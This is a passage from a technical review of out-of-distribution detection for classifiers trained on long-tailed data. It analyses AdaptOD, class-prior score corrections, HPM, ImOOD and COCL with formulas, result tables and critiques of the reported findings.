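| COCL + update | 93.89 | 79.81 | 73.27 |
| AdaptOD (its loss + update) | 94.69 | 81.93 | 74.32 |

Full AdaptOD performs best on all three datasets. Its FPR95, here the share of OOD images wrongly accepted, is 27.26% on CIFAR10-LT, compared with 32.83% for the balanced energy loss. The corresponding figures are 67.37% and 74.86% on CIFAR100-LT, and 72.91% and 76.98% on ImageNet-LT. Its accuracy after logit adjustment is also one to two percentage points higher.

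Without the update, AdaptOD's loss is within 0.2 points of the balanced energy loss on the CIFAR sets and slightly behind COCL. Most of AdaptOD's lead comes from information in the test inputs, which the other methods don't use. When all three get the same update, AdaptOD is still ahead by 0.8 to 2.1 points, so its loss seems to suit the update better.

The update can replace most of the training on outliers. A network with neither of AdaptOD's losses, apparently one trained only on ID images, had an AUROC of 80.33% on CIFAR10-LT, and the update alone raised it to 92.63%. The update also helps where the balanced loss failed. With CIFAR100-LT as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the update raised the AUROC with the plain energy loss from 61.15% to 70.42%, and full AdaptOD reached 72.77%.

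Miao and colleagues also tested head and tail classes separately. On CIFAR10-LT, AdaptOD separated tail images from OOD images with an AUROC of 93.40%, compared with 83.45% for the plain energy loss. For head images, the figures were 98.20% and 95.88%. The size of the tail gain is uncertain because the reported results seem inconsistent. The overall AUROC should be the average of the head and tail results weighted by group size, but the plain loss's figures would require about 68% of the images to be head images, while COCL's would require 31%. Unless the split leaves out a middle group, the results can't all come from the same test.

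### When the detector misjudges test inputs

The update depends on judging correctly which test inputs are OOD. Miao and colleagues measured the effect of mistakes in this judgment by giving the method the true labels of the OOD inputs. FPR95 fell by about two points on each dataset, for example from 27.26% to 25.02% on CIFAR10-LT. On CIFAR100-LT, performance was fairly stable when they varied the threshold between 2.5 and 3.5 standard deviations below the mean. The update stops helping if the threshold is so high that many ID images enter the average, or so low that few OOD images do.

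Mistakes are likely to hurt tail classes most, since their images tend to have low $G$. In the earlier example, suppose the detector misjudges many trucks and the truck entry of $P$ rises from 1 to 9. The truck image's score drops from 11 to 3.0 and the unknown image's only from 3.5 to 3.1, so the truck image now looks more unknown than the unknown image. The judgement uses the original $G$ and a fixed threshold, so a wrong entry in $P$ doesn't make the next wrong judgement more likely. AUTO, an earlier method, retrains the network on its own judgements at test time, so its mistakes can make later ones more likely. Combined with AdaptOD's loss, AUTO reached an AUROC of 92.89% on CIFAR10-LT, compared with 94.69% for AdaptOD's own update.

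The update benefits from how common OOD inputs are in the benchmark. The SVHN test has 26,032 OOD images and 10,000 ID images. If the threshold caught 80% of the OOD images and 1% of the ID images, only about 0.5% of the inputs in the average would be ID images included by mistake. If just 1% of the inputs were OOD, the same threshold would raise that share to 55%.

The printed threshold also seems unlikely to work. $G$ grows exponentially as energy falls, so its standard deviation can easily exceed a third of its mean. $R$ is then negative, and no input can fall below it. This happens even if half of the ID images have an energy of −10 and the other half −11. Since the update improves even detectors whose training doesn't make energies more equal, the experiments may have used the threshold on another scale, such as the logarithm of $G$. Anyone reimplementing AdaptOD should check how many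 test inputs the threshold selects.

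## Correcting the detection score for class frequency

The balanced energy loss requires outliers and another round of training. A post-hoc correction avoids the extra training by changing only the detection score. It can't lower classification accuracy, because the predicted classes stay the same. *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) bases the correction on the class prior of the training data. ImOOD, a 2024 method by Liu and colleagues, builds a related correction into the training loss.

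### The class prior as the reference for unknown inputs

MSP rates an input as most unknown when all classes get the same probability. GradNorm, another post-hoc score, refers to the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ explicitly. It measures the divergence between $\mathcal{U}$ and the softmax output $p(x)$, then takes the size of the gradient with respect to the network weights $w$:

$$S_{GradNorm}(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial\, D_{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\Vert\, p(x))}{\partial w} \right\rVert_1 .$$

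A high score indicates an ID input. If $w$ is the weights of the last layer, the score equals $\lVert h(x)\rVert_1 \sum_j |p_j(x) - 1/k|$, which is the size of the features times the distance of the output from uniform.

Jiang and colleagues argue that when class frequencies are unequal, the reference should be the class prior $\pi$. They assume that an OOD image and an ID class label are independent, and describe three situations where this holds. In the first, the images depend only on their classes, as with sketches of cars (ID) and animals (OOD). In the second, ID and OOD images differ in style, as with photographs of cars and handwritten digits. In the third, they share a style, as with MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothes. The ID label does not affect the OOD image in each case, so Bayes' rule gives $P(Y_{in}=y \mid X_{out}=x) = \pi_y$ for every OOD image.

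The independence is easy to accept, but the argument then treats the network's softmax output on an OOD image as equal to this probability, which would give every unknown image the same output. That is unlikely for images as different as a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 and a house number. It is more plausible that outputs on unfamiliar images should only lean towards head classes, because a network that finds nothing informative in an image minimises its expected classification loss by predicting the class prior.

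For MSP and GradNorm, the correction replaces the uniform distribution with the prior:

$$S_{RP+MSP}(x) = \max_i\big(p_i(x) - \pi_i\big), \qquad S_{RP+GradNorm}(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\, p(x))}{\partial w} \right\rVert_1 .$$

For scores with no explicit link to the uniform distribution, it multiplies the score by a weight that is small when the output resembles the prior:

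$$S_{RW}(x) = S(x)\,\big(1 - \cos(p(x), \pi)\big).$$

$S$ has to be high for ID inputs, so energy must enter with its sign reversed, which the printed formula omits.

The class sizes of CIFAR10-LT show what the two corrections do. The middle columns give GradNorm's sum over classes, without the feature size:

| Softmax output | Distance from uniform | Distance from prior | Weight $1-\cos$ |
|---|---|---|---|
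| Certain of airplane | 1.80 | 1.19 | 0.20 |
| Certain of truck | 1.80 | 1.99 | 0.99 |
| Equal to the prior | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0.98 | 0.37 |

Both corrections lower the score of an output that matches the prior, and both favour trucks, but airplanes lose much of their advantage over unknown inputs. The table also suggests that the method suits only networks trained without OE, because it gives a uniform output more weight than a confident airplane prediction, and OE trains networks to produce uniform outputs for outliers.

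### Which gains hold up

Jiang and colleagues trained networks on seven subsets of ImageNet with increasingly unequal class sizes. They also trained on balanced sets with the same number of images, a control that the 2022 benchmark lacks. MSP, ODIN, energy and GradNorm all detected out-of-distribution inputs less well after training on unequal classes than on balanced ones, so having less data isn't the only cause.

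The main results are for ImageNet-LT-a8, the most imbalanced subset, with a ResNet101 and four OOD sets. FPR95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted.

| Score | Correction | AUROC: before → after | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Replace | 60.03 → 60.71 | 95.44 → 94.48 |
| GradNorm | Replace | 71.26 → 76.05 | 80.45 → 70.12 |
| Energy | Re-weight | 59.93 → 73.02 | 95.30 → 78.75 |
| ODIN | Re-weight | 60.69 → 77.73 | 95.52 → 72.72 |

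The correction hardly changes MSP, probably because the priors are tiny when there are 1,000 classes. In the standard ImageNet-LT, the largest class has about 1.1% of the images, so the correction subtracts at most about 0.011 from a probability.

The large gain for ODIN comes almost entirely from the weight. ODIN divides the logits by 1,000 before the softmax, so a top logit 20 above the average raises the score by only about 2%. The weight varies far more, so it determines most of the ranking. The weight alone reaches an AUROC of 77.65% when used as the score, nearly the same as re-weighted ODIN.

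The weight is unstable. When Jiang and colleagues drew ten new datasets with the same degree of imbalance, the weight alone averaged only 65.5%, below unmodified GradNorm at 72.4%. GradNorm with the prior reached 75.1%, a gain of 2.7 points, compared with 4.8 in the main experiment. On iNaturalist, the OOD set where the prior had helped GradNorm most, the gain shrank from 8.7 points to 2.5.

Separate results for head classes (over 100 training images) and tail classes (under 20) show who benefits. These are AUROCs for GradNorm before and after replacement, from the main experiment:

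| OOD set | Head classes | Tail classes |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 82.68 → 87.56 | 82.51 → 93.38 |
| SUN | 73.13 → 68.13 | 75.13 → 81.82 |
| Places | 68.86 → 61.71 | 71.64 → 78.51 |
| Textures | 51.61 → 52.56 | 58.62 → 69.40 |

Tail classes gain on all four sets, but head classes lose five to seven points on the two sets of scenes, SUN and Places. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GradNorm confuses tail classes with unknown inputs and that the prior fixes this. Before the correction, GradNorm's FPR95 is three to nine points higher for tail classes than for head classes. By AUROC, however, tail classes were already about as easy to separate from unknown inputs as head classes, or easier, so the correction overcorrects on SUN and Places.

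Dividing by the prior, with $\max_i p_i/\pi_i$ as the score, gives even more uneven results. AUROC rises from MSP's 63.95% to 81.76% on iNaturalist but falls from 66.84% to 54.90% on Places.

The corrections can help even when training already compensates for class size. For a ResNet50 trained with the LDAM loss, re-weighting raised the AUROC of the energy score from 61.73% to 79.16%. When training used CMO, which creates extra images of rare classes, the gain was only 1.67 points.

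OOD images that resemble the known classes are harder to detect. On an imbalanced CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, re-weighting raised the AUROC of the energy score from 83.61% to 85.40%, but replacement lowered that of MSP from 81.76% to 74.75%. GradNorm, the best of the four uncorrected scores on ImageNet-LT-a8, was worse than guessing here both before the correction (29.21%) and after it (40.62%). With the roles of the two datasets reversed, re-weighting changed AUROC by less than 0.2 points.

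### Post-hoc scores on more extreme tails

A fixed prior can do serious harm when a few classes dominate completely. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested one on laser scans of streets, in which a network labels every point. Roads and buildings account for most points, and class sizes differ by several orders of magnitude. All the detectors below use energy and train with the same outlier strategy:

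| Correction | AUROC | FPR95 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.50 | 4.33 | 56.88 |
| Fixed class prior | 97.99 | 3.72 | 23.87 |
| Balanced energy loss | 98.47 | 3.17 | 57.05 |
| Learned weight | 99.37 | 2.35 | 66.54 |

The fixed prior cuts average precision by more than half, while AUROC barely changes and FPR95 improves slightly. Unknown objects make up a tiny share of the points, so a small fraction of road points with high OOD scores is enough to outnumber them. The formula suggests how road points could get these scores. If road dominates the prior, the network's output for a point it confidently labels "road" is close to the prior, so the point's weight is near zero, like that of an unknown point.

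Li and colleagues instead learn the weight. An attention module compares each point's logits with a learned vector for every class and returns a weight of at least 1. They train the module together with the network, so the method is no longer post-hoc.

Peng and colleagues keep the network fixed and remove the effect of class size from the features, without using the prior. They start from the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class mean, relative to how much that class varies in each direction. Long-tailed training data causes two problems for this distance. In the networks they plotted, tail features were about 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as head features, so length partly reflects class size. Tail classes also have too few images to estimate their own covariance matrices, because a matrix estimated from $n$ images has a rank of at most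 $n-1$.

Their score, hyperspherical pooled Mahalanobis (HPM), scales every feature vector to length 1 and uses one covariance matrix for all classes:

$$s_{HPM}(x) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c), \qquad z = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert_2}.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean of the scaled features of class $c$. $\Sigma$ pools the deviations of all training images from their class means and adds a small constant to the diagonal so that the matrix has an inverse. A high score indicates an OOD input. On a plain classifier trained with logit adjustment and no outliers, the AUROCs were:

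| Score | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.32 | 67.96 |
| Energy | 85.06 | 73.44 |
| Mahalanobis, raw features | 46.49 | 50.40 |
| Pooled covariance only | 45.39 | 54.81 |
| Scaling to length 1 only | 77.65 | 71.95 |
| HPM | 85.67 | 78.35 |

Scaling the features to equal length accounts for most of the improvement. Pooling adds little with raw features but six to eight points with scaled ones. HPM scores nearly five points higher than energy on CIFAR100-LT but only 0.61 points higher on CIFAR10-LT. It was the best of the six scores for all seven CIFAR100-LT models trained without outliers. On CIFAR10-LT, energy did better than HPM for two of the seven models, including PATT (90.17% against 86.78%).

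On CIFAR10-LT, a ResNet18 maps 512 features to 10 logits, so at least 502 directions in feature space have no effect on the energy, but HPM can use them. However, HPM still estimates each tail class's mean from few images, and its pooled covariance weights all images equally, so airplane images contribute about 40% of it.

A better score also can't recover distinctions that the network never learned. On ImageNet-100-LT, HPM raised the plain classifier's AUROC from 52.85% to just 63.47%. According to *MARVEL*, post-hoc methods that prune or cut off activations may also remove weak signals that rare classes depend on when they apply a single rule to all classes.

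Liu and colleagues tested two general post-hoc detectors from 2024 on CIFAR10-LT. NECO, which uses the geometry of the features, reached an AUROC of 85.15%, and fDBD, which uses distances to the decision boundaries, reached 87.90%. Their own best method reached 93.55%, but it trains on outliers, so the comparison is weak evidence about which detection score is better.

### Deriving ImOOD's bias term

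ImOOD starts from the difference between an imbalanced training set and an ideal one with equal classes. Let $P(i \mid x)$ be the probability that $x$ belongs to any known class. The probability of a particular class $y$ is then

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x, i)\, P(i \mid x),$$

where $P(y \mid x, i)$ is the usual softmax output. Bayes' rule gives one expression for the imbalanced data and one for the balanced data:

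$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,\pi_y}{P(x)}, \qquad P^{bal}(y \mid x) = \frac{P^{bal}(x \mid y)\cdot \frac{1}{k}}{P^{bal}(x)}.$$

Liu and colleagues assume that $P^{bal}(x) = P(x)$. Dividing the second expression by the first then gives

$$P^{bal}(y \mid x) = \gamma_y(x)\,\frac{P(y \mid x)}{\pi_y}, \qquad \gamma_y(x) = \frac{1}{k}\,\frac{P^{bal}(x \mid y)}{P(x \mid y)}.$$

Summing over the known classes produces the bias term $\beta(x)$:

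$$P^{bal}(i \mid x) = \beta(x)\,P(i \mid x), \qquad \beta(x) = \sum_y \gamma_y(x)\,\frac{P(y \mid x, i)}{\pi_y}.$$

With equal classes, $\beta$ is 1 for every input. Now take two classes with priors of 0.9 and 0.1 and a constant factor $\gamma = 1/2$:

| Input | Softmax output | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tail image | 0.2, 0.8 | $\tfrac12(0.22 + 8) \approx 4.1$ |
| Outlier resembling the head class | 0.9, 0.1 | $\tfrac12(1 + 1) = 1$ |
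| Certain head image | 1, 0 | $\tfrac12(1.11 + 0) \approx 0.56$ |
| Outlier with a uniform output | 0.5, 0.5 | $\tfrac12(0.56 + 5) \approx 2.8$ |

The correction raises the tail image's score relative to the outlier that resembles the head class, which addresses both errors Liu and colleagues counted. But it lowers the score, relative to that outlier, of a head image that the model classifies with certainty, and it raises the score of an outlier with a uniform output.

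The multiplier can also push a probability above 100%. If the detector gives the tail image a 50% chance of being ID, the corrected value is about 206%. This happens because the correction assumes that $P^{bal}(x) = P(x)$. Balancing the classes makes tail images more common, so $P(x)$ can't stay the same for every image if only the class frequencies change.

Without that assumption, the exact correction is easy to find. Suppose that the images within each class, the OOD images and the overall share of ID images all stay the same. Balancing then changes the density of ID images at $x$ from $\sum_y \pi_y P(x \mid y)$ to $\frac1k\sum_y P(x \mid y)$. The ratio of the two is $\beta(x)$ with $\gamma = 1/k$, and it multiplies the odds instead of the probability:

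$$\frac{P^{bal}(i \mid x)}{1 - P^{bal}(i \mid x)} = \beta(x)\,\frac{P(i \mid x)}{1 - P(i \mid x)}.$$

The tail image's odds rise from 1 to 4.1, so its chance of being ID goes from 50% to 80%.

Whether to make this correction depends on the class frequencies expected in use. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, weight classes in the opposite direction. They train features on a sphere, as PATT does, and score an input by

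$$S(z) = \tau \log \sum_y \pi_y\, e^{\mu_y^\top z/\tau},$$

so a rare class contributes less. This is reasonable if rare classes stay rare in use, but the usual benchmarks test with equal classes.

Burapacheep and Li tested only a mild imbalance, made by removing half of the images from five CIFAR-10 classes or ten CIFAR-100 classes. On the imbalanced CIFAR-10, their score had an FPR95 of 19.48% on dissimilar OOD sets, compared with 40.15% for ASH, a post-hoc method that prunes activations. They didn't report results for the same score without the prior, so it is unclear whether the prior helped.

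### How the training loss uses the term

ImOOD adds one output to the network, $g(x)$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into the probability of being ID. An ordinary detector of this kind trains $\sigma(g)$ on ID images (target 1) and auxiliary outliers (target 0). ImOOD wants $\sigma(g)$ to represent the balanced probability, so the loss uses $\sigma(g)/\beta$, the corresponding probability on imbalanced data. In terms of $g$, this subtracts an offset:

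$$L_{ood} = L_{BCE}\big(g - \Delta,\, t\big), \qquad \Delta = \log\big[(\beta - 1)e^{g} + \beta\big].$$

$L_{BCE}$ is the binary cross-entropy and $t$ is the target. In the last line of the derivation in the paper's appendix, the final $\beta$ is misprinted as 1.

If the tail image in the example has $\sigma(g) = 0.5$, the loss uses $0.5/4.1 \approx 0.12$ instead and rises from 0.69 to 2.11, so training pushes $g$ up harder. For an outlier that the classifier assigns entirely to the head class, an ID probability of 0.3 becomes 0.54, and the loss rises from 0.36 to 0.78.

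Liu and colleagues never let $\Delta$ fall below zero for ID images or rise above zero for outliers. The correction can therefore make the target harder to reach but never easier, which departs from the derivation. A second loss keeps the balanced probability from exceeding 1:

$$L_\gamma = \max\big(0,\; \beta(x)\,\sigma(g(x)) - 1\big).$$

A linear layer computes the factors $\gamma_y(x)$ from the features. Only $L_\gamma$ trains this layer, and only $L_{ood}$ trains the detector output, although both losses affect the shared features. At test time, the detector uses $\sigma(g)$ alone.

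### What the ablation says about the theory

On CIFAR10-LT, Liu and colleagues compared different versions of the factor:

| Factor $\gamma$ | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90.06 | 88.72 | 33.39 | 78.22 |
| Constant, $1/k$ | 89.75 | 86.28 | 32.67 | 78.50 |
| Learned for each class | 92.04 | 91.32 | 31.24 | 79.16 |
| Learned for each class and input | 92.23 | 91.92 | 29.95 | 79.56 |

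A constant factor lowers AUROC slightly, while a learned factor raises it by about two points. Nearly all of that gain comes from learning one number per class. Making the factor depend on the input improves FPR95 by a further 1.29 points but adds only 0.19 points of AUROC. That is less than the spread of 0.26 points that Liu and colleagues report for ImOOD combined with PASCL.

These results are hard to reconcile with the theory. CIFAR10-LT changes only the class frequencies of CIFAR-10, so each class keeps the same underlying distribution of images. By its definition, $\gamma$ should then be $1/k$ for every class and input, but using that value didn't help.

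The learned factors are higher for head classes than for tail classes, which partly cancels the division by $\pi_y$. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network overestimating $P(x \mid y)$ for tail images because it sees so few of them. The training procedure suggests a simpler explanation, because $L_\gamma$ only lowers the factors, and does so most strongly where $1/\pi_y$ is large. For an image that the network is certain is a known truck, the loss stops lowering $\gamma$ at about 0.004, compared with 0.40 for an airplane. Factors trained this way would tend to be lower for tail classes even if the network estimated every likelihood correctly.

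Once the factors are free, the ratio $\gamma_y/\pi_y$ can take any positive value. The loss uses only this ratio, so the prior no longer constrains it, and the gain doesn't confirm that the bias has the predicted size. The derivation explains why tail images and outliers that resemble head classes should get opposite corrections, but not how large those corrections should be. The learned weights may also be compensating for the small number of tail images instead of for class frequency.

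The constant factor's failure isn't a clear refutation either, because the loss scales probabilities, whereas the exact correction scales odds. With $\gamma = 1/k$, an image that the classifier is certain is an airplane has $\beta \approx 0.25$, so $\sigma(g)/\beta$ exceeds 1 whenever the detector gives the image more than a 25% chance of being ID. $\Delta$ is then undefined unless the code clips the ratio. The exact correction would use $\Delta = \log \beta$, which the ablation doesn't test.

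Whatever the explanation, the learned correction improves several kinds of detector. On CIFAR10-LT it raised AUROC from 89.91% to 91.52% for OE, from 90.27% to 91.41% for energy and from 88.26% to 89.30% for Mahalanobis distance. Liu and colleagues also combined it with PASCL and COCL:

| ID dataset | PASCL → with ImOOD | COCL → with ImOOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 90.99 → 92.93 | 93.28 → 93.55 |
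| CIFAR100-LT | 73.32 → 74.23 | 78.25 → 78.50 |
| ImageNet-LT | 68.00 → 74.69 | 73.87 → 75.84 |

About three quarters of the CIFAR100-LT gain over PASCL comes from SVHN, and the gains over COCL on the CIFAR sets are no larger than the usual spread between runs. The ImageNet-LT gain over PASCL is much larger, but it appears to include the effect of switching from OE to a separate detector output, and there is no ImageNet-LT result for that output alone.

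### Applying the correction only at inference

Liu and colleagues also multiplied a trained detector's ID probability by $\beta(x)$ without retraining the detector. It had been trained on auxiliary outliers, so this version still depends on them.

| Detector on CIFAR10-LT | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90.06 | 88.72 | 33.39 |
| Constant factor, at inference | 90.34 | 88.45 | 32.10 |
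| Factor fitted to another model, at inference | 90.86 | 88.95 | 30.80 |
| Learned factor, in training | 92.23 | 91.92 | 29.95 |

The constant factor makes little difference. The better version uses a quadratic curve fitted to the factors that another model had learned for each predicted class. It achieves about three quarters of the FPR95 improvement from training, but little more than a third of the AUROC gain. It also requires a model already trained with ImOOD. AdaptOD's test-time update avoids this requirement by estimating its class weights from the test inputs.

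For a comparison with the class-prior method, Liu and colleagues used ImageNet-LT-a8 and a MobileNet. Since that method uses no real outliers, they trained ImOOD with artificial ones generated by a technique called VOS. ImOOD had the higher AUROC on all four OOD sets:

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class prior (re-weighted ODIN) | 82.51 | 80.08 | 74.33 | 69.58 |
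| ImOOD with artificial outliers | 86.15 | 81.29 | 77.57 | 72.82 |

The average gain is 2.8 points, and average FPR95 falls from 73.2% to 68.5%. But the class-prior method only rescores an already trained network, while ImOOD trains one with artificial outliers and logit adjustment. Without a result for the same training minus the bias term, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from ImOOD's correction.

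## One extra class for outliers

ImOOD gives the network a separate output for detection. Outlier class learning instead adds one more class to the classifier and trains it to take the unknown inputs. The network then has $k+1$ logits, and every auxiliary outlier gets the label $k+1$:

$$L_{OCL} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{out}}\big[-\log p_{k+1}(x)\big].$$

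The OOD score is the probability of class $k+1$. If the score is below the threshold, the detector assigns the input to the most probable known class. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, had already used an outlier class in NTOM, one of the detectors in the 2022 benchmark. Miao and colleagues tested the plain version on long-tailed data and then built their own method, COCL, on it.

### An outlier class compared with outlier exposure

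FPR95 here is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted.

| Training | CIFAR10-LT: AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy | CIFAR100-LT: AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 89.76 | 53.19 | 73.59 | 73.52 | 86.30 | 39.42 |
| OE + logit adjustment | 89.46 | 53.38 | 73.93 | 73.44 | 86.13 | 42.06 |
| Outlier class | 89.91 | 41.13 | 74.48 | 73.56 | 81.93 | 41.54 |
| Outlier class + re-weighting | 90.45 | 38.86 | 74.84 | 74.23 | 79.45 | 42.06 |
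| Outlier class + τ-normalisation | 90.95 | 37.91 | 75.14 | 74.57 | 81.27 | 44.21 |
| Outlier class + logit adjustment | 91.56 | 36.50 | 76.67 | 74.77 | 80.33 | 43.02 |

On its own, the outlier class barely changes AUROC, but it lowers FPR95 on CIFAR10-LT by 12 points. About four fifths of that drop comes from Textures, LSUN and Places365. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, FPR95 falls by only 2.5 points, and AUROC drops from 83.32% to 82.04%.

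If two detectors have the same AUROC and one does better at a particular threshold, it must do worse at others. AP-out rises from 87.22% to 90.38%, but AP-in falls from 89.45% to 88.15%, which suggests that the loss is among the inputs the detector scores as most in-distribution, where more OOD images now appear. The separate results for head and tail classes are consistent with this. On CIFAR10-LT, the outlier class cuts FPR95 from 72.10% to 52.73% when the test contains only tail and OOD images, but raises it from 20.57% to 22.67% when the test contains only head and OOD images.

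The size of the benefit therefore depends on the threshold. Keeping 95% of ID images means accepting many hard images from tail classes, and the outlier class helps with those. The benefit nearly disappears when the threshold is set to detect 95% of OOD images instead. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* reports that on CIFAR10-LT, DAC, an earlier detector with one extra class, wrongly rejected 31.99% of ID images at that threshold, compared with 32.81% for OE.

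Logit adjustment raises AUROC by 1.65 points on CIFAR10-LT when the network has an outlier class, but it does not improve OE. The two models may have been trained differently, though. The AUROC and accuracy for OE with logit adjustment are identical to those in the 2022 benchmark, where training ran longer than the 100 epochs that Miao and colleagues used for their own models.

### Why removing the uniform target could help

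An outlier class makes a weaker demand than OE's uniform target, because the loss for an outlier is

$$-\log p_{k+1}(x) = \log\big(1 + e^{-E(x) - f_{k+1}(x)}\big),$$

where $E(x)$ is the energy computed from the $k$ known classes. The known logits enter only through their energy. The loss can approach zero while the truck and airplane logits differ by any amount, as long as the outlier logit is well above both. This leaves room for the wide margins between tail and head logits that logit adjustment asks for.

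Under OE, an outlier can pull the last layer's truck weights towards its own features. With an outlier class, the target probability for every known class is zero, so an outlier can only push those weights away. The push is proportional to the outlier's truck probability and is tiny for most outliers.

The detection scores differ too. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived what each score would be with unlimited data and perfect training. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that $x$ is an ID image, and $c(x)$ the probability of its most likely class if it is one. Then

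$$\text{outlier class:}\quad 1 - p_{k+1}(x) = q(x), \qquad \text{OE:}\quad \max_y p_y(x) = q(x)\Big[c(x) - \frac1k\Big] + \frac1k .$$

The outlier-class score depends only on how likely the image is to be ID, while the OE score also falls when the network splits its prediction between classes. Suppose there are ten classes, and the network gives a truck image a 90% probability of being ID but divides its prediction evenly between truck and automobile, so $q = 0.9$ and $c = 0.5$. For an unknown image that looks a little like an airplane, $q = 0.5$ and $c = 0.95$. The OE score is 0.46 for the truck and about 0.53 for the unknown image, so OE wrongly ranks the unknown image as more likely to be ID. The outlier class gives 0.9 and 0.5, which ranks them correctly. OE is likely to penalize tail images most, because a network trained on only 50 trucks will often split its prediction on a new one.

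Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the energy loss with two margins also ranks images by $q(x)$ under ideal conditions, so it should share the outlier class's advantage. It did on ImageNet-LT, where Miao and colleagues report an FPR95 of 90.98% for OE, 77.46% for the outlier class and 76.89% for the energy loss. All three AUROCs were between 68% and 70%.

On balanced CIFAR, however, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the methods perform similarly when trained in the same way. The difference between the scores may matter only when many known images have an uncertain class. The theory also assumes that the training outliers cover every kind of outlier the detector will meet. If they don't, also requiring a confident class prediction can be a useful second check.

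An outlier class still shares features and a softmax with the known classes. *MARVEL* argues that tying detection to classification confuses belonging to a rare class with belonging to no known class. It trains a separate "outlier expert" that only separates ID from OOD images, alongside three classifiers for different parts of the class distribution.

### COCL's two training losses

COCL adds two losses to $L_{OCL}$, one for tail classes and one for head classes. It also applies a correction at inference. The smallest 40% of classes count as tail and the largest 40% as head, so on CIFAR10-LT deer and dog are in neither group.

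The tail loss addresses the shortage of tail images in a batch. Each tail class $c$ gets a prototype $m_c$, a vector that the network learns during training. For an image $x$ of tail class $y$, with $z(x)$ the projected features, the loss is

$$L_t(x) = -\log \frac{e^{z(x)^\top m_y/t}}{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{tail}} e^{z(x)^\top m_c/t} + \sum_{o} e^{z(x)^\top z(o)/t}},$$

where $o$ runs over the outliers in the batch and $t = 0.07$. The paper prints the loss without the minus sign, which would push images away from their own prototypes. Unlike PASCL, COCL doesn't need a second truck in the batch, because the truck prototype is always available.

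The head loss keeps outliers away from head images:

$$L_h(o) = \max\big(0,\; \lVert z(o) - z(o^+)\rVert^2 - \lVert z(o) - z(h)\rVert^2 + 1\big).$$

Here $o^+$ is the outlier in the batch farthest from $o$, and $h$ is a random head image. If their squared distances from $o$ are 1.2 and 1.5, the loss is 0.7. The loss is zero only when the squared distance to $h$ exceeds the squared distance to $o^+$ by at least 1. Head images never serve as anchors, because Miao and colleagues expect that ordinary two-way contrastive learning would strengthen the bias towards head classes.

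This loss pulls outliers together, which PASCL is designed to avoid. Doing so makes sense in COCL because a single class has to cover all the outliers. The total loss is $L_{OCL} + 0.05\,L_t + 0.1\,L_h$, with $\gamma = 0.05$.

### Calibration with the outlier class included

At inference, COCL applies logit adjustment to all $k+1$ classes:

$$P(y=i \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x) - \tau\log n_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k+1} e^{f_j(x) - \tau\log n_j}}.$$

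For the known classes, $n_i$ is the class prior, counted on the training data. The outlier class has no natural prior, because nobody knows how common unknown inputs will be. Miao and colleagues set $n_{k+1} = 1$, the sum of all the known priors, because they consider detection as important as classification.

With $\tau = 1$, the outlier logit stays where it is, since $\log 1 = 0$, and every known logit rises. On CIFAR10-LT the airplane logit rises by 0.91 and the truck logit by 5.51. The following example uses invented logits and leaves out the other eight classes:

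| Image | Logits (airplane, truck, outlier) | OOD score before | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 1, 2, 4 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Unclear airplane | 3, −3, 3 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Outlier resembling an airplane | 2, −3, 4 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Outlier resembling a truck | 0, 1, 5 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

For the truck image, the sum of exponentials before calibration is $2.7 + 7.4 + 54.6 = 64.7$, and the outlier class accounts for 84% of it. Calibration divides the airplane term by 0.403 and the truck term by 0.00403, so the sum becomes $6.7 + 1833 + 54.6 = 1895$ and the outlier class's share falls to 3%. This clearly separates the truck from the outlier that resembles an airplane, which was almost indistinguishable from it before calibration.

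Calibration has the same effect on the outlier that resembles a truck. Before calibration, this outlier had the highest OOD score of the four images. Afterwards, its score is lower than that of the unclear airplane, so no threshold can separate the two known images from the two outliers.

Miao and colleagues argue that this case is unusual because OOD images tend to have high logits for head classes, and their tail logits are usually lower than those of real tail images. On average, calibration improves detection on all three ID datasets, which supports their argument. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set for CIFAR10-LT, where pickup trucks could easily be mistaken for trucks, full COCL still reaches an AUROC of 86.63%, compared with 82.04% for the plain outlier class.

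With the datasets reversed, COCL doesn't beat OE (62.05% against 62.60%). Miao and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two datasets, which makes the outlier class hard to learn. Consistent with this, the plain outlier class did worse than both methods, at 60.29%. Sorting the accepted OOD images by predicted class, as Liu and colleagues did for OE, would show whether calibration moves errors from head classes to tail classes.

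The prior of 1 itself has no effect on these detection results. The odds of the outlier class are

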